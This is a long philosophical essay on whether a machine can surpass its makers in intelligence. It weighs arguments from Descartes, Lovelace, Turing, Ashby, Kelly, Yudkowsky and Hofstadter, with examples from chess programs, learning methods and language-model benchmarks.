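# Can a machine be cleverer than the people who build it?

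## What it means to be cleverer than one's maker

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work for which people need intelligence, such as playing chess, diagnosing a disease or writing a program. People have asked whether such a machine could become cleverer than its makers for nearly as long as the field has existed. In 1965 I. J. Good, a colleague of the computing pioneer Alan Turing, thought that it could. He imagined a machine that far surpasses "any man however clever" in every intellectual activity, including the design of machines (quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*). Many people find this absurd. They reason that people are limited and make mistakes, so the machines they build will be limited and make mistakes too, and nobody should fear or hope for very much from these machines.

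Chris Gousmett, a retired information management professional in New Zealand, argues in the Otago Daily Times piece *Is it possible that AI could outsmart humans?* that an AI system can never be more intelligent than its designers, because they would have to be more intelligent than the system to know how to build it. Robert Marks, an engineer interviewed for Mind Matters' *Sorry, AI can’t do our thinking for us* (2019), grants that his calculator adds faster than he does. But he denies that programs could keep writing better programs, because that takes creativity, which he thinks has to come from the programmer. A columnist for The Blaze, an American opinion site, argues that AI models repeat imperfect information, so it is naive to expect better intelligence from them than from their creators.

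### Three claims that travel together

The everyday view contains three claims, each of which needs different evidence. The *maker's limit* is the claim that a machine cannot be more intelligent than the people who design or teach it. The *deflationary argument* is that if intelligence is a computation that a machine can copy, it is less remarkable than we assumed, and perhaps less powerful. The *inference from fallibility* is that because machines make mistakes, as we do, both the harm and the good they can do will stay within familiar bounds.

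The deflationary argument is often more a mood than a piece of reasoning. In *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (American Scientist, 2019), Peter Denning and Ted Lewis describe how people stop considering a machine intelligent once engineers succeed in building it: "As soon as the magic is explained, the allure fades." This observation is about people's admiration for the machine, which is a separate matter from whether the machine loses any of its power.

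None of these claims implies the others. The best diagnostician in the world still gets some patients wrong, so a machine could be fallible and yet more capable than anyone alive. A million copies of a machine no cleverer than an ordinary clerk could do a great deal of good or harm without breaching the maker's limit. The deflationary argument is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the maker's limit, because it assumes that the copying works, whereas Gousmett denies that people can design a system that even matches their own capabilities. He bases his conclusion that there is nothing to fear on a separate claim, that a program has no self and so cannot form its own goals, though he allows that a programmer might write something destructive into the code.

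### Cleverer at what, and than whom

Calling a machine "cleverer" means little without saying at what task and than whom. A pocket calculator is better at long division than the engineers who designed it, but it can't decide which sum to do. A chess program can beat its programmers at chess but can't fill in a tax return. Gousmett would answer that computing quickly is not intelligence, since the machine does not know what its numbers mean. He may be right about what the word means. But then defenders of the maker's limit need to list in advance the tasks that do count. Otherwise they can exclude each task as soon as a machine does it well, and no evidence could ever bear on the claim.

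The choice of rival matters as much. Outplaying the designer of a chess program is a low bar, since the designer may be a mediocre player. Outplaying the best expert is a higher bar, and outdoing humanity working together, with its libraries, laboratories and division of labour, is higher still. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, treats parity with that combined ability as a later stage than parity with the human baseline. Taken literally, the maker's limit concerns the designer or teacher. But when a system has learned from the writing of millions of people, it is not obvious who the maker is, and a defender of the limit can move from "no cleverer than its programmers" to "no cleverer than all of us together" without noticing the change.

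The phrase "human level" can mislead in the same way. It should mean performing as well as a specified group of people on a specified task. The economist Jason Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, advises readers who see a claim that AI outperformed humans to check who those humans were. One of his examples compares a chatbot's answers to 195 medical questions with those of physicians who had been replying to strangers on a Reddit forum. The comparison covers only forum replies and doesn't test how those physicians perform in their clinics. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes the opposite mistake, anthropofabulation, which is scoring a machine against an inflated standard of human competence that few people would meet.

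A machine can also be ahead in different respects. A journalism student interviewed for *Comparing Human Ability with Generative AI* spent two and a half hours on a news story, while an AI system produced three versions in seconds. That is a lead in speed and in number. A lead in judgement would mean better answers, of a kind the student could not match with a free week and a room full of colleagues. (The student did admit that the machine's standardized news writing was better than his or her own, which is a different point from the seconds.)

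One way to test whether a machine is cleverer than its designer or only faster is to give the designer more time. With a pencil and an afternoon, a calculator's designer could close most of the gap. Chess is a harder case. A program that examined a million positions a second would look at 180 million in a three-minute move, and a person checking one every second, without sleeping, would need nearly six years to do the same. In principle the program's advantage is only speed, but to its opponent it looks exactly like better judgement. Denning and Lewis are right that a supercomputer is not intelligent merely because it runs a billion times faster than a person. But speed used to compare alternatives can lead to better choices, so the distinction between speed and judgement is less firm than it sounds.

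### Whether there is one scale

In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but is less intelligent in other ways. Kelly thinks minds are bundles of many abilities, each with its own range. He expects engineering trade-offs among these abilities, so a machine that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialised one. He points out that machines as a class already run faster and lift more than humans, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

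In *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten replied that playing center field in baseball takes many skills, including running, throwing and hitting, yet every major-league center fielder is far better at it than he is, because they are better at every one of those skills. The logic is sound. If *A* is at least as good as *B* on every ability, and better on at least one, then *A* is better overall however anyone weighs the abilities. If each is better at something, the ranking depends on the weights. A reader commenting on Felten's post pointed out that we know the component skills of a center fielder, but it is much less clear that we have such a list for intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the same point, arguing that for any formula that yields an overall score,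 another formula, about as plausible, will yield a very different one.

Test scores provide evidence both for and against a single general ability in language models. On the benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) compared in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), models that do well on one tend to do well on the others, and a single underlying component accounts for 90 percent of the variation among 19 models on five tests. Yet scores on one coding test and one test of hard general knowledge were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.04. The common component also seems to be weakening. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) cites an analysis by Krakauer in which its share fell from as much as 92 percent to roughly 64 percent as models specialised in reasoning appeared. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) takes a reasonable middle view, that one number per model predicts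 scores well but the better model at coding may be the worse one at handling images. Even a strong common component among language models would not justify placing people on the same scale. The models are all trained to predict internet text, and *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) hypothesises that this shared objective dominates their performance across tests.

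Kelly's objection applies equally to predictions of superhuman machines and to the claim that machines can never be smarter than their makers. If "smarter than humans" has no meaning, both claims are meaningless. Machines and people can still be compared task by task, as Kelly himself does when he calls the calculator a genius in math.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once directed MIT's AI laboratory, raises a different worry, that people mistake a machine's performance for competence. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015), he grants that computers play chess better than people but denies that they have human competence at chess. A chess program cannot explain why certain kinds of move are good or teach them to somebody else, as a good human player can, and it has no idea that it is playing a game. (His description of all chess programs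 as brute-force search is now out of date, but the distinction does not depend on it.) As Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him, we use cues from how a person performs one task to estimate that person's wider ability. This works tolerably for people but fails for machines. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks applies the warning to humanoid robots that dance and somersault on floors for which their makers have optimised each movement, but cannot find their way round a cluttered, unfamiliar house as a four-year-old can.

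It is just as easy to mistake a superficial failure for a lack of ability. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* gives the example of a reader whose view is blocked but who can still read. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Chaz Firestone asks when a machine's odd failures reflect a real lack of ability and when they are only superficial. So how well a machine plays chess is no evidence of how well it opens doors, or vice versa. Brooks's warning limits how far we can generalize from a result, but the result itself is still valid.

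### Where a machine's ability comes from

The idea that a machine is limited by its maker is most persuasive if one pictures a programmer writing down everything the machine is to do. Rule-based programs do work this way. People state the knowledge as instructions of the form "if this, then that". XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed in 1980, applied such rules to a customer's requirements and recommended a configuration of computer equipment. All the knowledge in such a program comes from people, and the machine adds speed and consistency. Denning and Lewis describe a bottleneck in this method, which is that experts often knew things they could not put as rules.

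Search needs much less from the expert. A classic chess program lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own replies to those, and so on to some depth. A formula scores the positions at the end of each line, for instance by counting pieces. The program then works backwards, assuming that the opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for the program, and plays the move with the best guaranteed score. People supply the rules of chess, the scoring formula and the procedure, but not the move itself, which may surprise them.

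Imitation training replaces written rules with examples. The learner is usually a neural network, a large set of simple units connected by adjustable numbers called weights. The training procedure feeds in an input, compares the output with the recorded answer, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this over a vast number of examples. For a face recogniser, the examples are photographs with names. For a language model, they are stretches of text, and the answer is whatever comes next. A language model that has had only this training is called a *base model*. The examples contain human mistakes as well as human knowledge, including knowledge that nobody could have stated as a rule. Because the procedure rewards agreement with the examples, the idea that a machine is limited by its maker's abilities looks most plausible for this method.

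Reinforcement learning can train a machine without example answers. The machine makes an attempt, something scores it, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely next time. In self-play, a program plays against a copy of itself and training makes the winner's moves more likely, so the program can start with the rules of the game and no recorded games. The scores come from a *verifier*, which is anything that reliably distinguishes good answers from bad ones, such as the rules of a game, a proof checker, or a test that software must pass. Human knowledge enters through the choice of task and through the verifier, but no one needs to know a good answer in advance.

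Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. Brooks, in his 2026 scorecard, gives the factorisation 549,755,813,701 = 712,321 × 771,781. Anyone with a pencil can confirm it in a few minutes, but almost nobody could find the two factors that way. A teacher who can only check answers may therefore be enough to train a pupil who can find them. But many tasks have no such checker. Denning and Lewis doubt that self-play would carry over to social life, where an observer has to infer the rules by watching. Developers of language models often use people's ratings of answers as the score instead, which brings back human judgement and its blind spots. They train many current models first by imitation and then by reinforcement.

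### What evidence could show

A sound philosophical argument could show that no possible machine can be cleverer than its maker. Because that claim covers every machine, one clear counterexample would refute it. Whether a machine's ability to copy intelligence implies anything about the power of intelligence is also a philosophical question, and measurement alone cannot settle it. Mathematics can identify conditions under which a learner must, or cannot, do better than its teachers, but whether real systems meet those conditions is an empirical question. Controlled experiments are useful here because the experimenter sets the teacher's ability and can trace any ability beyond the teacher's to the learner's training.

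Results from games and research can show that machines have outperformed their designers, or the best experts, on particular tasks. They are weaker evidence of why, and they tend to come from tasks with a clear score. Studies of machine error can show how often machines fail and whether they fail where people do, which bears on the inference from fallibility. Measurements of what greater ability achieves, for example in forecasting or production, test the suggestion that intelligence is less powerful than we assumed. They could find large gains on some tasks and hardly any on others. Accident reports can prove that a fallible machine can cause a certain kind of harm. They cannot show how often this happens without a count of the occasions when nothing went wrong, and they do not set an upper limit on the harm a more capable machine might do.

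## The argument that a maker cannot make something greater than itself

People who believe that a maker cannot make something greater than itself rarely argue for it at length, perhaps because it seems to follow from a much older principle, that nothing can give what it does not have. René Descartes stated a famous version in the third of his *Meditations* (1641). He wrote that the total cause of a thing must contain at least as much reality as the thing itself, because the thing can get its reality only from its cause. One of his examples was a stone, which can begin to exist only if whatever produces it contains everything in the stone, in the same form or a higher one. Descartes used the principle in a proof that God exists. He had an idea of an infinite and perfect being, judged that a finite mind could not have produced this idea by itself, and concluded that a perfect being had put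 it there.

Applied to machines, the argument runs as follows.

1. A machine gets all its ability from the people who make it.
2. People cannot give a machine more ability than they have themselves.
3. Therefore no machine can have more ability than the people who make it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. Descartes gives the second premise less support than one might expect, because his scale of reality has very few steps. An infinite substance has more reality than a finite one, and a finite substance has more than a property such as a colour. A brilliant machine and a dull one would both be finite substances, on the same step as their maker.

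Marin Mersenne, a friar who collected objections to Descartes's *Meditations*, included a counterexample to the principle. People then thought that sun, rain and earth could produce flies and plants, although none of the three is alive. Descartes replied that either animals have no perfection that lifeless bodies lack, or sun, rain and earth are not their complete cause. Someone defending the principle can use the second answer for a machine too, by counting everything that shaped it as part of its maker. The principle may then survive, but it no longer shows that a machine can't be cleverer than its programmer.

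Even so, the principle feels right, and Kevin Kelly suggests a reason in The Technium's *The Paradox of Up-Creation*. Most things we make in our own image are poor copies. Puppets don't breathe and statues don't reproduce, so we come to think that some of the maker's power is lost in the making. Kelly also points out that we overlook many exceptions. Children surpass their parents, and some characters in novels outlive their authors by centuries.

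### Lovelace's remark and Turing's replies

The first premise has a classic defence from 1843, when the English mathematician Ada Lovelace described the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never completed. She did not think the engine could originate anything. "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform," she wrote. Halpern's *No Ghost in the Machine* reprints the whole passage, in which Lovelace warns readers against overrating the engine and also against undervaluing it once they find that they had overrated it. But she also says that it cannot anticipate any truths, and that its business is to make available what we already know. If she is right, anything clever in a machine's work was already in the orders people gave it.

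Alan Turing answered Lovelace a century later in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He agreed that nothing she had seen gave her a reason to credit the Analytical Engine with originality, but he denied that this settled what the engine could do. It was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, it could mimic any other machine that works in discrete steps. If any such machine can originate something, the Analytical Engine could have done so too. The argument leaves open whether any such machine can, but it does show that one cannot infer the limits of computers from the programs people have written so far. Turing thought that people make this mistake about machines all the time, much as English children may decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

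Turing then took up two variants of Lovelace's remark. The first is that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing asked who can be certain that his own original work did not grow from what his teachers taught him. If having causes stops a machine's work from being original, it stops ours too. The second is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines surprised him frequently, mostly because he had worked out what to expect hurriedly and carelessly. That reply is weak, as he partly saw, because we can be surprised through our own mistakes. A traveller who misreads a timetable is surprised by the train, but this doesn't make the train original. Halpern jokes that a magician's elephant surprises us if it vanishes on cue, surprises us more if it fails to vanish, and surprises us again if it vanishes while we are laughing.

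Turing's better argument is that people expect no surprises from a machine because they assume that anyone who knows a fact also knows all its consequences. The rules of chess fit on a page or two, and anyone who has learned them has, in a sense, all the information needed to play perfectly. Yet nobody plays perfectly, because working out what follows from the rules is hard. A designer can know how to order a search without knowing what it will find. If the machine works out more of the consequences than its designer can, it finds moves the designer would not have found, even though nobody has given it a new fact about chess.

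Mark Halpern, who joined IBM's programming research division in 1957, thinks that Turing failed to refute Lovelace. He takes her sentence to mean that a computer can do all of what we know how to order, and only that. The "all", he argues, explains why computers keep astonishing us, since we keep finding better algorithms (step-by-step procedures) for them to carry out. People did the thinking and preserved it in the program, and he compares crediting it to the computer with looking for an orchestra inside a CD player. He calls it shabby of Turing to make anything of the missing word "only", which he thinks Lovelace plainly intended. Halpern is probably right about what she meant, but Turing's argument from universal computers does not depend on it.

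The CD player is a good test of Halpern's view, and the comparison fails. A CD plays back music that an orchestra has already played, but the programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had not stored moves they had already thought of. They had stored a way of finding moves. Halpern also replies that Deep Blue did not play chess at all, because chess is a test of human concentration, memory and feel for familiar patterns, and the machine got round these by sheer speed. One can define chess that way, but Deep Blue would still have beaten its programmers.

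Halpern's discussion of machine learning weakens his own argument. He describes a program that learns from thousands of pictures to tell cats from other things. Nobody knows what it looks for, and it might be only a bright pixel in a corner of every cat picture. Halpern predicts that once investigators find out, people will regard the program as just more software. They may well do so, but by his own account the programmers did not know which features to use, and the program got them from the pictures. If "whatever we know how to order it to perform" includes ordering a machine to find out something that nobody knows, Lovelace's sentence is true of every computer and doesn't limit how clever any of them can be.

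### Ashby's chess-player

Turing had hoped to build a machine that learned by trial. While working on an early digital computer, he wrote to the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby that the computer could try out variations of behaviour and accept or reject them in the way Ashby had described. Ashby was a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and of the early writers he examined the argument about makers most carefully. *Bibliography* (Asaro, 1999) lists two pieces from 1952 in which he discussed a mechanical chess-player: an article entitled "Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?" and a contribution to a conference on cybernetics.

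There was no longer much doubt that a machine could beat its designer. In *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had already said this might well happen. He added that an annoyed designer could retaliate by altering the program, and that the machine's chief weakness was that it did not learn from its mistakes. Arthur Samuel's checkers program would soon remove that weakness in a simpler game. Ashby wanted to know whether a machine could develop better judgement than the person who built it, so he ruled out any machine that wins by brute calculation, looking further ahead than its designer.

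Excluding victories by calculation concedes more to the sceptic than he is entitled to, because the claim that a maker cannot make something greater than itself, as people usually state it, covers those victories too. But the exclusion limits the question to judgement, where the claim looks safest, since it is hard to see how a machine could get better judgement from its designer than the designer has.

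Ashby compared the designer to a father who plays mediocre chess and wants his son to become champion. If the father teaches the boy his own rules and insists that he follow them, the boy will play like his father. Adding more rules of the same kind would only hold him more firmly at that level. A mediocre player's rules are mostly sensible, but they forbid some of the best moves. For example, a rule against giving up the queen for a pawn will keep a beginner out of trouble in most games and also stop him from making that sacrifice when it would win. At some point the father has to let the boy try moves that look wrong and find out what happens.

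Ashby proposed the same remedy for the machine. It would have a source of random variation, so that it sometimes played in ways its designer would not have chosen, and it would keep the variations that led to wins and drop those that led to losses. The designer would have to know the rules well enough to make the machine detect checkmate, but he would not have to recognise a good move.

Two engineers, Julian Bigelow and Jerome Wiesner, objected that randomness adds no information, and that trying moves at random is no better than trying them systematically. Both objections seem to me correct, but neither hurts the main argument. A source of random numbers contains no information about chess. If nobody has any idea where the good variations lie, a machine that works through a list without repeating itself will find them at least as quickly as one that picks at random. But the information about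 chess enters when the machine plays a game and records the result. No amount of randomness would make it play better without a record of wins and losses, but with one it could improve even if it took its variations from a printed list. Chance is useful because it doesn't depend on the designer's opinions about what is worth trying, and a list has the same advantage so long as the designer does not strike out the moves he finds silly.

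*Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of Ashby's collected papers introduced by their editor, connects his question to the argument from design, which holds that the order in nature must come from a designer because a mechanism cannot show more design than someone put into it. In the editor's summary, Ashby answers that a machine can show more design than its designer put in if it can use information from its own experience. The true designer is then both the person who built the machine and the environment that sends it information. This is close to Descartes's reply about the flies, since in both cases the cause includes more than it first seemed to. For chess, the extra part of the cause consists of games and their results, which a father who is a mediocre player can arrange for his son as easily as a champion can.

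### Selecting something that will do the selecting

Ashby returned to the subject in his 1956 paper, "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier", and fairly stated the opposing argument that a device can select only what its designer has made it select, so it can do no more than he can. He called this plausible and looked for the mistake by comparing the argument with an older one. Medieval engineers knew that no arrangement of levers and pulleys gives out more work than a man puts in, and they must often have concluded that no machine could amplify a man's power. Yet a stoker with a shovel can keep every wheel in a factory turning. This is consistent with the conservation of energy, because he uses a little energy to lift coal into a furnace and the burning coal releases far more.

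Ashby thought intelligence was above all a matter of selection. Possible answers are easy to generate. He calculated that the collisions of molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, read as a code, spell out the identity cos²*x* + sin²*x* = 1 more than a hundred thousand times a second, along with just as many false equations of the same length. A child who learns mathematics writes fewer equations, because she stops writing down the false ones. A stoker uses a little energy to release much more, and amplifying intelligence similarly requires using a small act of selection to start a larger one. For example, a gardener who picks a sieve has selected something that will sort out the stones for him.

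Ashby also illustrated this with numbers. Suppose you know two plumbers, Brown and Green, and decide to call Green. You have chosen between two possibilities, which is one bit of selection. Your secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the telephone directory, which is about 15.6 bits, since 2 to the power of 15.6 is roughly 50,000.

The example establishes that a small choice can trigger a much larger one. It is less good as an example of intelligence, because looking up a number takes very little, and the reason the secretary can do it so well is that somebody else compiled the directory. As with the stoker's coal, the main supply comes from outside the person who starts the process. (Ashby was carried away when he suggested that an amplifier as powerful as the factory's would give a worker an IQ of a million. IQ places people relative to other people, so the figure doesn't mean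 anything.)

Ashby went on to sketch how such a machine would work. A testing device would be attached to the system in which you want to find a solution, and would disturb the system whenever some condition failed. Ashby proved a small theorem that if the whole ever comes to rest, its state meets the condition, because in any other state the testing device would have kept things moving. His own Homeostat was a modest working example. It had four boxes of electrical parts that acted on one another, and it came to rest only when four needles were steady at their central positions. A bystander could set the connections however he liked. The machine then tried one setting after another, from about 300,000 combinations that Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers, until the needles settled. Ashby had not foreseen which combinations would work. The table also supports Bigelow and Wiesner,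 since numbers printed in advance worked perfectly well.

The theorem does not guarantee that the system will ever come to rest, or how soon, and Ashby devoted half of his paper to this difficulty. Suppose that a solution has a thousand parts and each part has a hundred possible values. If the machine can test only complete combinations, it faces 100¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, too many to search at any conceivable speed. If it can test each part separately, it needs at most 100,000 tests, which would take little more than a day at one test a second. The first case is like a combination lock that opens only when every dial is right, and the second is like a lock in which each dial clicks when it reaches the right number. Ashby hoped that social and economic problems would be more like the second lock, though he conceded that nobody had properly explored the question. For the argument about makers, this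 means that a way of telling good answers from bad ones is not always enough, because a machine that can test only complete answers may search for ever.

### Whether evolution settles the matter

Natural selection has produced clever things without being clever. In 1868 Robert Beverley, a critic of Darwin, complained that the theory makes absolute ignorance the maker of everything in nature. On Darwin's account, he wrote, to make a perfect and beautiful machine "it is not requisite to know how to make it." Beverley thought nobody could take such an idea seriously. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks Beverley described Darwin's discovery exactly, and calls it a strange inversion of reasoning. Organisms vary, they pass on their traits, and some leave more offspring than others. Over enough generations, this produced eyes without anyone understanding optics, and eventually animals that do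 understand optics. Dennett finds the same inversion in Turing, who showed that a machine can do arithmetic perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is. On this view, understanding arises late, from parts and processes that don't understand anything.

For anyone who accepts evolution, the general principle behind the second premise is false, because natural selection has no intelligence and still produced intelligent animals. A defender of the principle can reply that natural selection was not the whole cause. The Technium also describes this position, in which human minds are faint copies of a greater mind behind the universe, so the greater never comes from the less. Kelly remarks that this view is, regrettably, no help to someone who wants to program a computer.

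But Kelly does not think that evolution settles the question about us. Evolution shows that a lesser thing can produce a greater one, but not that every lesser thing can. A frog isn't intelligent enough to invent software that could guide a frog's head to a fly, and a chimpanzee probably isn't either. So there seems to be a threshold, and we assume "with much hubris and without any proof" that human beings are above it. Perhaps we differ from chimpanzees only in being able to imagine a level that we can't reach. Turing had asked whether some minds, or some machines, might be above a similar threshold. He compared most minds to an atomic pile below critical size, in which a neutron from outside causes a disturbance that soon dies away. The mathematician John von Neumann suspected that there is a threshold of complexity for machines that build other machines.

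Kelly's logic is right, and enthusiasts who appeal to evolution often skip this step. His reading of the evidence is less convincing. He calls the record of attempts "negative and bleak", with Deep Blue as the one promising exception, and he discounts even that because Kasparov was rattled by a move he thought only a human could have found. That record is now badly out of date. Even in 1997, Kasparov's nerves had no bearing on whether a machine could surpass its makers. They may account for his defeat, but he did not build Deep Blue, and the people who did could not have played chess at anything like its level.

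In *Building Something Smarter*, Yudkowsky (2008) argues that people can make something better than themselves, since they have already done so with chess programs. If you give a program its moves, it will play no better than you do. To make it play better, you have to give it a search for winning moves. You can then no longer predict exactly what it will do, although you may be able to predict that it will be good by a standard you understand. Yudkowsky also rejects the claim that Deep Blue's builders must really be as good at chess as it was because everything it did came from them. The same reasoning, he argues, would credit Kasparov's games to natural selection and the laws of physics.

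Deep Blue refutes the maker's limit in its general form. It does not answer Ashby's question, because it won largely by looking further ahead, which Ashby had forbidden. It also did not work out for itself how to judge positions. *Ghosts in the Machine*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, warns against imagining that one could build a very fast processor and tell it to make whatever moves it thinks best. The processor cannot think about moves until someone builds the part that does so, and programmers who are weak players still have to build that part.

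Yudkowsky and Ashby differ over how much this leaves for the designer to do. Ashby would have the machine generate possibilities at random and select among them by testing. Yudkowsky thinks that in engineering, testing usually does very little of the selection. If you try four promising designs and keep the best one, the trial contributes at most two bits. Nearly all the selection happened earlier, when somebody thought of four designs worth trying out of the countless number that would have failed. He has a point, but the engineer's good ideas also draw on other people's trials. A car designer knows which metals crack and which shapes cut through the air because other people broke many samples and ran many wind tunnel tests. So Yudkowsky and Ashby may disagree less than it appears, and neither supports the view that everything must come from the designer's own head.

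### What a designer has to supply

The strength of the argument depends on which of three things a designer supplies: answers, a way of searching for answers, or a way of recognising good ones. The argument looks compelling when we treat "ability" as one thing that a maker either has or lacks.

The argument is nearly right when the designer supplies the answers. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* argues that if a programmer specifies every good move for a chess computer, the computer can be no better than its designer. The machine still has a small advantage, because it doesn't get tired or forget the moves. It might beat its designer in the fifth hour of a match, but it would play no better than he does at his best.

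The second premise says that people cannot give a machine more ability than they have. If this means the ability to *find* good answers, the premise is false. A designer can give a machine a search procedure that he could carry out himself only in principle, and the procedure finds answers he would not have found. The results are still only as good as the standard used to judge them. A chess program that scores positions by counting pieces will win a pawn while its opponent prepares an attack that lies further ahead than the program searches. Searching further ahead removes some of these mistakes, because the search then reaches a checkmate, which the program can recognise without a scoring formula.

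That leaves the standard, which could be the designer's own judgement, with him approving or rejecting whatever the machine offers. The machine can achieve a lot this way, since checking an answer is often easier than finding it. *the legend of john henry's cerebellum*, an essay on Ashby's ideas, takes Ashby's central point to be that people can build a machine to solve problems they can't solve themselves, provided they can recognise a solution. Such a machine can find answers its designer couldn't, but it is still limited by his ability to judge them. If the best move in a chess game looks like a blunder to him, he will reject it every time the machine proposes it.

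Turing proposed making a learning machine by starting with a program like a child's mind and educating it with rewards and punishments. He compared this procedure to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement taking the place of natural selection, and expected it to be faster. But where that judgement is the only test, the experimenter's blind spots can limit what the machine learns.

A machine can acquire better judgement than its designer only if something other than the designer's judgement does the selecting. This can be the result of a game, a measurement, a proof checker or, in evolution, the death of less well-adapted animals. The first premise fails in these cases because part of the machine's ability comes from the results and not from the people who made it. I think the only part of the old principle one can keep is that better judgement must have some source.

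The designer still chooses the criterion for selection. This is easy to do well in chess, where everyone agrees what counts as winning, but much harder in the problems that Ashby most wanted to solve. One task he proposed for his amplifier was to find a form of social organisation with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income of £500 a year. A machine might find one that nobody had thought of. But a police state that put everybody to work might also meet all three conditions, and the machine would accept it because the designer had not included a condition that ruled it out.

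## If intelligence can be copied, is it less impressive and less powerful?

If a machine can learn good judgement from a record of wins and losses, good judgement may seem like less of an achievement. The deflationary argument is a reasoned version of this impression.

1. Intelligence is a computation.
2. A machine can copy any computation.
3. A thing that people can copy and explain is less remarkable than they had supposed.
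4. Therefore we should expect less of intelligence, both the good it can do and the harm.

Some philosophers dispute the first step, and the rest of the argument depends on it. The fourth step, a prediction about power, does not follow from the third, a judgement of worth, because admiring a thing less does not make it weaker. Smallpox was dangerous even though the virus that causes it is tiny, does little except copy itself, and has a genetic code that biologists can write out in full.

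A deflationist could repair the argument by saying that awe inflated our expectations of intelligence. People who expected great things of it because they thought it was a kind of magic no longer have that reason once it turns out not to be. This is fair, but it affects only the expectations that rested on awe. We believe that intelligent beings can wipe out smallpox because people did it, and that remains true whatever their brains are made of. No such record supports the belief that a clever enough machine could solve any problem in an afternoon, so the deflationist is right to be suspicious of it.

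Copying might lower the worth of intelligence even if explaining it does not. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then working at OpenAI, had AI systems write poems and draw pictures. In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, he says he never wanted to frame the results, because he could get a thousand others, just as good on average, by refreshing the page. There was little point in showing them to his friends, who could do the same. He suspects that people will stay special because we are mortal and get only one chance, but he adds that this is "no defense" against an AI that doesn't care about our kind of specialness.

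When a program is copied, each copy becomes cheaper but no worse at its job. The thousandth copy of a program that reads X-rays reads them as well as the first. Copying does reduce one kind of power, the advantage over rivals. If two chess players consult the same program, neither gains an advantage over the other.

Aaronson calls it "Justaism" when people say that a language model is "justa" next-word predictor and conclude that it can't matter much. When a reader of his blog wrote that such a model only seems to interpret sentences and only seems to learn, he replied that it would then only seem to change civilization. A commenter, Seth Finkelstein, complained that Aaronson had picked weak opponents, and that a better critic would say that the model has no internal picture of the world. This objection is better because, unlike calling the model "just" a next-word predictor, it implies that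 the model should fail at certain tasks, which can be tested.

### Hofstadter's fear

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist whose book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) drew many readers into AI, felt the third step more keenly than most. In a passage that Davis quotes in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, he speculated that a program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. It might even turn down a game because it was bored and preferred to talk about poetry. By February 1996, when Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov but lost the match, Hofstadter had changed his mind. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he said in *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Spokesman-Review. Now he realized that it didn't. He thought music and literature were different because they needed a soul, and that it would be terrible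 if a computer produced them at an artistic level.

A program called EMI composed mazurkas in the style of Chopin. At the Eastman School of Music, Douglas Hofstadter had a pianist play one of these and a little-known mazurka by Chopin, and many of the faculty mistook the program's piece for the real one. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and his former doctoral student, tells the story in *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019). In 2014 she heard him tell a room of Google engineers that he was terrified. By her account, he mainly feared that intelligence and creativity would prove too easy to produce. If a small chip could trivialize minds like Chopin's, he told her, "it would destroy my sense of what humanity is about." He also worried that machines would one day far surpass his children, though he was sceptical that this would happen soon.

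After Deep Blue's victory in 1997, Douglas Hofstadter wrote that he did not expect full human intelligence to come from anything with a far simpler architecture than a brain. Language models shook this belief. In 2023 he told Amy Jo Kim, in *Doug Hofstadter*, an episode of her podcast, that he would never have expected deep thinking from a network whose signals travel in only one direction. (This is only half right. The signals do travel one way while the model produces a word, but that word is then fed back in, along with all the earlier ones, to produce the next.) He said the human mind was perhaps "not so mysterious" as he had imagined, and the thought made him feel "diminished".

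Hofstadter saw this as a reason to worry, where a deflationist would have been reassured. He had believed that machines would need hundreds of years even to approach the human mind, and that they would approach it from below. Once he gave up that belief, he thought they might soon be "far more intelligent than us", and as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches. He did not think they were there yet. He had recently seen ChatGPT offer a proof that every number of the form 3*n* + 1 is odd, which is false when *n* is 1.

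Hofstadter reasonably infers that if minds are easier to make than we thought, they may also be easier to surpass, but it doesn't follow that they are. A method that learns from human writing might work surprisingly well up to the level of the writers and then stall. His distress isn't evidence either way. His failed predictions are better evidence, because he had thought about the matter for decades and still overestimated how hard chess and conversation would be to mechanize.

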